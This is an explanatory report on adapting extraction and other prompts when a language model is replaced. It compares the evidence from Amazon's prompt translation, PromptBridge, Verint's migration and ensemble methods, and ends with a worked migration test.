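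Prompts can sometimes be much shorter after a model update. According to i-SCOOP, Anthropic removed more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

This advice is compatible with the finding that unstated requirements are more likely to fail after an update, because OpenAI's warning is mainly about instructions for how to work, while Yang and colleagues studied what the finished answer should contain. In an extraction prompt, an instruction to list all the entities before writing any triples is a good candidate for removal. The definitions of the labels and the rule for missing values should stay, because they describe the finished records.

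The guides offer advice rather than controlled experiments, and none of the update studies above tested extraction prompts on GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models. The closest evidence is the test described earlier, in which Giordano and Razniewski used one prompt to recall facts from successive OpenAI models. F1 dropped sharply with GPT-5.2, then recovered. Running a second prompt on the same models would help show whether GPT-5.2 responded differently to that wording or would have stated fewer facts with any prompt.

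## How can a prompt be adapted to a new model?

A good first step is to run the old prompt on the new model and fix only what fails. Automatic rewriting can do better, but in the test closest to extraction it added only about one F1 point. A company that tried five rewrites of a question-answering prompt found that none was clearly better on both of its test sets.

Most developers do little more than change the model's name in their code. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 5,139 code changes on GitHub that appeared to replace a retired OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. About 8% involved changes to prompts, and 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. These shares are rough, because only 62% of a hand-checked sample were real migrations. Since developers usually reuse the old prompt, it is the right control, and a new prompt is worth the work only if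 it performs better.

### Amazon's prompt translation

In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested prompt adaptation at Amazon on 128,000 labelled product records. The model reads a product's title and description and fills in attributes, such as a laptop's screen size or a T-shirt's colour. It writes "[NO]" if the input doesn't give the value and "[NA]" if the attribute doesn't apply.

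The researchers divide a prompt into three parts: the task definitions, the output structure (such as the JSON schema) and the interface, which covers the format of the conversation and the role the model is told to play. They keep the task definitions fixed and search for a better version of the other two parts:

1. Collect the new model's features from its documentation, such as how strictly it follows schemas.
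2. Use them to generate a new structure and interface, and combine these with the old task definitions.
3. Reject the prompt if its output can't be parsed, breaks the schema or violates a policy.
4. Score the remaining prompts on labelled records, keep the best one and repeat.

The score subtracts a penalty for risk:

U = J − λ · Risk

J is the F1 over all attributes together. Risk rises with schema and policy violations, and when the output changes between runs of the same prompt. The weight λ sets how much risk lowers a prompt's score. Suppose prompt A has an F1 of 0.77 and a risk of 0.10, while prompt B has an F1 of 0.76 and a risk of 0.02. With λ = 0.5, A scores 0.72 and B scores 0.75, so the search ranks B higher even though its F1 is slightly lower.

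These are the F1 scores for prompts that used only text, with the cost per record:

| Model | Old prompt | Translated prompt | Human rewrite | Cost, old to translated (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 75.05% | 76.50% | 76.61% | 0.039 to 0.047 |
| Nova Pro | 74.84% | 76.28% | Not reported | 0.52 to 0.62 |
| Nova Premier | 77.47% | 77.94% | 77.38% | 1.71 to 1.78 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.70% | 78.26% | Not reported | 5.12 to 16.24 |
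| Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.92% | 77.49% | Not reported | 5.12 to 16.24 |

The translated prompt beat the old one on all five models, by an average of 0.9 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so the gains are probably not due to the choice of test records. The margin doesn't cover errors in the labels, though, and people had checked only about half of them. The paper also reports larger gains, such as 2.2 points on Nova Lite, but those prompts also included product images, so the gains can't be attributed to wording alone.

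Most of the improvement came from filling in more fields. On Nova Lite, recall rose from 67.8% to 71.6%, while precision fell from 83.2% to 82.2%. A team that minds wrong values more than missing ones might prefer the old prompt. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the translated prompt gained half a point but would raise the cost of processing 128,000 records from about $6,600 to about $20,800 at the listed prices.

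The search is error-prone. By default it scored each candidate on only ten records, which gives a standard error of about 13 points for a right-or-wrong score near 77%. The researchers therefore had to confirm their choices on larger validation and test sets. When they replaced their search with a random one, F1 fell by about two points on average, more than the whole gain from translation in the table.

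Venkataraman and colleagues conclude that task definitions transfer reliably, while structure and interface need to be adapted. But they kept the definitions fixed in every translation, so the experiment can't show whether changing them would have helped. The F1 scores also don't distinguish replies that failed to parse from those with wrong values.

The Nova models, which Amazon develops, had the two largest gains. The paper is labelled an ICLR 2026 conference paper, but the ICLR 2026 Workshop on Recursive Self-Improvement's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists it as a workshop poster, and workshops usually review papers less strictly than the main conference. The more practical benefit may be saved labour, though only compared with a manual rewrite, since reusing the old prompt requires no rewriting. The researchers estimate that a manual rewrite takes 60 person-days per model and an automated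 one takes two, with similar F1 scores.

### PromptBridge

Amazon's method has to run a new search for every prompt. In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by learning general rules for adapting one model's prompts to another. For each of 54 programming tasks, they tuned one prompt for the source model and another for the target model. GPT-5 then compared the pairs and summarised the consistent differences. It uses this summary to rewrite prompts for new tasks, without any labelled examples from those tasks.

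The main experiment moved prompts from GPT-4o to three other models. These are averages over five programming benchmarks:

| Target model | Old prompt | Rewritten by GPT-5 without the summary | PromptBridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5% | 62.7% | 69.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

PromptBridge beat the old prompt on every benchmark with every target model. Asking GPT-5 for a better prompt was less reliable. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, GPT-5's prompt lowered o3's accuracy from 48.6% to 31.9%.

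However, the old prompt in this table was not tuned on GPT-4o. The paper describes it as a default prompt, so the table mostly shows that PromptBridge can improve an ordinary prompt. The largest gain, from 40.1% to 58.8% on o4-mini, was on CodeContests. That benchmark wasn't entirely new to the method, because 24 of the 54 training tasks came from its training portion.

A software repair test is more relevant because it started from a tuned prompt. Wang and colleagues tuned a prompt on o4-mini for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in code. With PromptBridge, o3 solved 27% more problems than it did with the reused prompt, Llama 3.1 70B solved 16% more, and GPT-4o solved 2.5% more.

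Results in other settings were weaker. On TravelPlanner, which tests holiday planning, o3 produced four acceptable plans out of 180 with PromptBridge, three with the default prompts and one with the prompts tuned on GPT-4o, judging by the reported percentages. In a programming system with four cooperating agents, when only one agent was moved to a new model, adapting its prompt lowered accuracy in four of six cases.

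None of the tasks was knowledge extraction, and the method requires 108 tuned prompts before it can adapt a new one. That could be worth the effort for a company moving hundreds of prompts between the same two models, but it is unlikely to be for a team with only one prompt.

### Verint's replacement of Claude 3 Haiku

A migration at Verint, which sells customer-service software, gives more support to keeping the old prompt. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, as they describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*. The system answers questions using only the texts in the prompt and returns its answers in XML, a format with labelled tags. As in extraction from text, the model must stay close to a source and produce output that a program can read.

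The old prompt worked well on several new models. With Nova 2 Lite, the system got nearly five percentage points more answers right than with Claude 3 Haiku, both on Verint's own questions and on HotpotQA. The team then tried five adapted prompts on Nova 2 Lite. The table gives the estimated change in correct answers compared with the old prompt on the same model, in percentage points, with 90% intervals:

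| Adapted prompt | Verint's questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's prompt optimiser | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| DSPy, tuned for word overlap | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
| DSPy, tuned for judged correctness | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |
| Manual, key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| Manual, with a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |

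DSPy is a toolkit for tuning prompts automatically. Its two prompts clearly helped on Verint's questions, although the paper's conclusion mentions no significant improvements. They helped partly because they made the model answer "I don't know" at least three times as often, so it gave fewer wrong answers. They did no better on HotpotQA, even though the tuning examples came from that dataset.

Verint's results don't contradict Amazon's, because tests as small as Verint's could have missed small gains. They used 200 HotpotQA questions and roughly 94 of Verint's own (the text says 51, but the published percentages suggest 94). The prompt with capitals, for example, could plausibly have produced as large a gain as Amazon's translation did.

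Format failures mattered more than these differences in accuracy. Verint dropped both of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models because they didn't consistently follow the XML format. Qwen3 32B had a similar problem, but adding examples of correctly formatted output quickly fixed it, and Verint chose that model as the main replacement. Where the provider supports it, constrained decoding can also fix the format without changes to the rest of the prompt.

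### Rewriting with a safety check

Optimisers can save experts work. Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk (2026) compared expert prompts with prompts tuned by GEPA for translation and for inserting required terms. Most differences across five model configurations were not statistically significant, though several models used the required terms more often with GEPA's prompts. GEPA may therefore also help with extraction prompts that must enforce a list of labels, but the study did not test whether either kind of prompt still works when the model changes.

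Cloud companies now offer such rewriting as a service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Introduces Advanced Prompt Optimization and Migration Tool* (2026) announces a tool that compares the original and optimised prompts on up to five models at once. Including the original prompt is useful because a team can then see whether the rewrite helped. Verint's poor result came from an earlier Amazon optimiser, so it may not apply to the new tool.

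For extraction, an automatic rewrite also has to leave the output schema intact. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) describes a procedure for this, which it applied to hospital discharge summaries. The researchers ran three versions of a prompt and looked for groups of records where one version disagreed with the other two. A model then rewrote that version, and the program accepted the rewrite only if:

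- the output had the same number of fields, with none missing or unexpected;
- every value came from the permitted set;
- no field had a new name;
- no field had disappeared.

The researchers then stopped changing the prompts and ran them once on records they had set aside. They wanted to make one prompt consistent with the other two, but the same checks would also suit a change of model. The checks keep malformed records out of the database, but not false ones. If the other two prompts share an error, the procedure could even introduce it into the third.

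### Can several prompts work better than one?

A team can also try to depend less on any single wording. It can choose prompts that work on two models, as in the AutoPrompt experiment with BERT and T5, or combine the answers from several prompts on the same model.

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) compared methods for reducing sensitivity to prompt formatting on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 9 billion parameters, and measured the spread in accuracy across ten formats. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two examples.

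Batch calibration did best. It works like the contextual calibration described earlier, but measures the model's bias on a group of real inputs instead of an empty one:

corrected score(y) = log P(y | x) − average of log P(y | x′) over the group

Batch calibration significantly reduced the spread on six of the eight models and raised average accuracy on all of them. But it assumes that the answers are about equally common. When the researchers made one answer correct in 90% of cases, its performance relative to the other methods dropped the most. Extraction data can be at least this uneven, as in the relation test described earlier. When most sentences express none of the listed relations, a model should favour "no relation", but batch calibration would counteract that preference.

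Template ensembles average the probabilities from several prompts. They reduced the spread on four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format can distort the average. Suppose two prompts give "employer" a probability of 0.6 and "residence" 0.4, while a third gives 0.1 and 0.9. "Residence" has the higher average, at 0.57, but "employer" would win a majority vote by two to one. Voting also works with commercial models that don't provide probabilities.

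Seleznyov and colleagues tested voting on ten of the tasks and found that it made the results more stable but hardly more accurate. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3, while accuracy rose by 0.1 points for each. Each extra prompt also required another call to the model.

Voting is harder for extraction because the prompts may return different numbers of triples. If one prompt returns "employer" and another returns "works at", they split the vote for the same fact, so all the prompts need the same list of labels. A majority rule also discards a true fact that only one prompt returns. The experiment varied only the formatting and didn't move any prompt between models, so it doesn't show that an ensemble makes migration easier.

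Fine-tuning on many formats raised accuracy substantially but did little to reduce sensitivity, narrowing the spread on only one of the eight models.

### A worked migration test

Suppose a team extracts triples from company reports, must replace its model and has 400 labelled passages. It uses 100 to write and compare prompts, and keeps the other 300 for a final test that it runs once. The test set should include passages with no relevant facts, passages with missing values and passages that caused problems before.

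Many teams start too late to run the old model for comparison. Kim estimates that developers made 82% of migrations after the shutdown date. The raw replies are worth saving along with the final records, because software can hide a model's errors. In some of the applications Kim studied, the software turned errors from a retired model into empty results, and one application identified every dog's breed as "Golden Retriever". In an extraction system, an empty result after an error would look like a passage with no facts.

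The team tests three prompts on the new model: the old prompt, the old prompt with a repaired format, and a fully adapted prompt. The repair might be one example of correct JSON or a stricter schema. The adapted prompt might also state rules that the old model followed by default, such as what to do with missing values. The team runs all four combinations of model and prompt three times on every passage, which takes 3,600 calls.

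It first counts the replies that its program can't read, then checks the triples in the rest. These invented results are averages over the three runs, with 600 triples in the reference list:

| | Unreadable replies | Triples returned | Correct triples | F1, all passages | F1, readable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old prompt | 3 | 580 | 480 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| New model, old prompt | 30 | 530 | 459 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
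| New model, adapted prompt | 3 | 590 | 499 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| New model, old prompt with repaired format | 3 | 586 | 504 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

For the last column, we assume that each passage has two reference triples and leave out the passages with unreadable replies.

Across all passages, the new model seems better than the old one only after the team adapts the prompt. The main problem is the format, since the old prompt does well whenever the reply is readable. Fixing only the format gives the best overall score, while the fully adapted prompt seems to have lost some factual accuracy. The unreadable replies may have come from unusually hard passages, so the team should also compare the prompts on the passages where all of them produced readable replies.

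The gap between 0.84 and 0.85 could easily be noise. A rough calculation for two prompts with similar scores shows how small a difference the test can detect. If d is the share of passages that only one of the two prompts handles correctly, and n is the number of passages, then:

standard error of the difference ≈ √(d/n)

With d = 0.10 and n = 300, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so a difference of less than about 3.6 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting a gain of 1.5 points, like Amazon's on Nova Lite, would take about 1,700 passages, and extra runs on the same 300 can't make up for the missing ones.

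If a language model does the scoring, people need to check some of its verdicts. On Verint's own questions, the best automatic scorer accepted 5 of the 14 answers that people had marked wrong. Casey and colleagues estimate that it accepts about 90% of right answers and 38% of wrong ones. At those rates, a real improvement of ten points would appear as only about five, because the scorer accepts many of the wrong answers that the better prompt avoids.

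The team should then compare individual triples, since Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicts which answers will regress. The repaired prompt has 24 more correct triples than the old system, but that could mean 60 gained and 36 lost. If 12 correct triples also turn wrong when the team reruns the old system, about 24 of the losses exceed normal variation. Reading all 36 may reveal a common cause, such as one relation label that the new model interprets differently. The team can fix that in the prompt, but it then needs fresh passages for another final test because it used the current ones to revise the prompt.

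If the repaired and adapted prompts still perform too similarly to tell apart, the repaired one is the better choice. It changes less of a prompt the team already understands and leaves fewer new instructions to revise for the next model.
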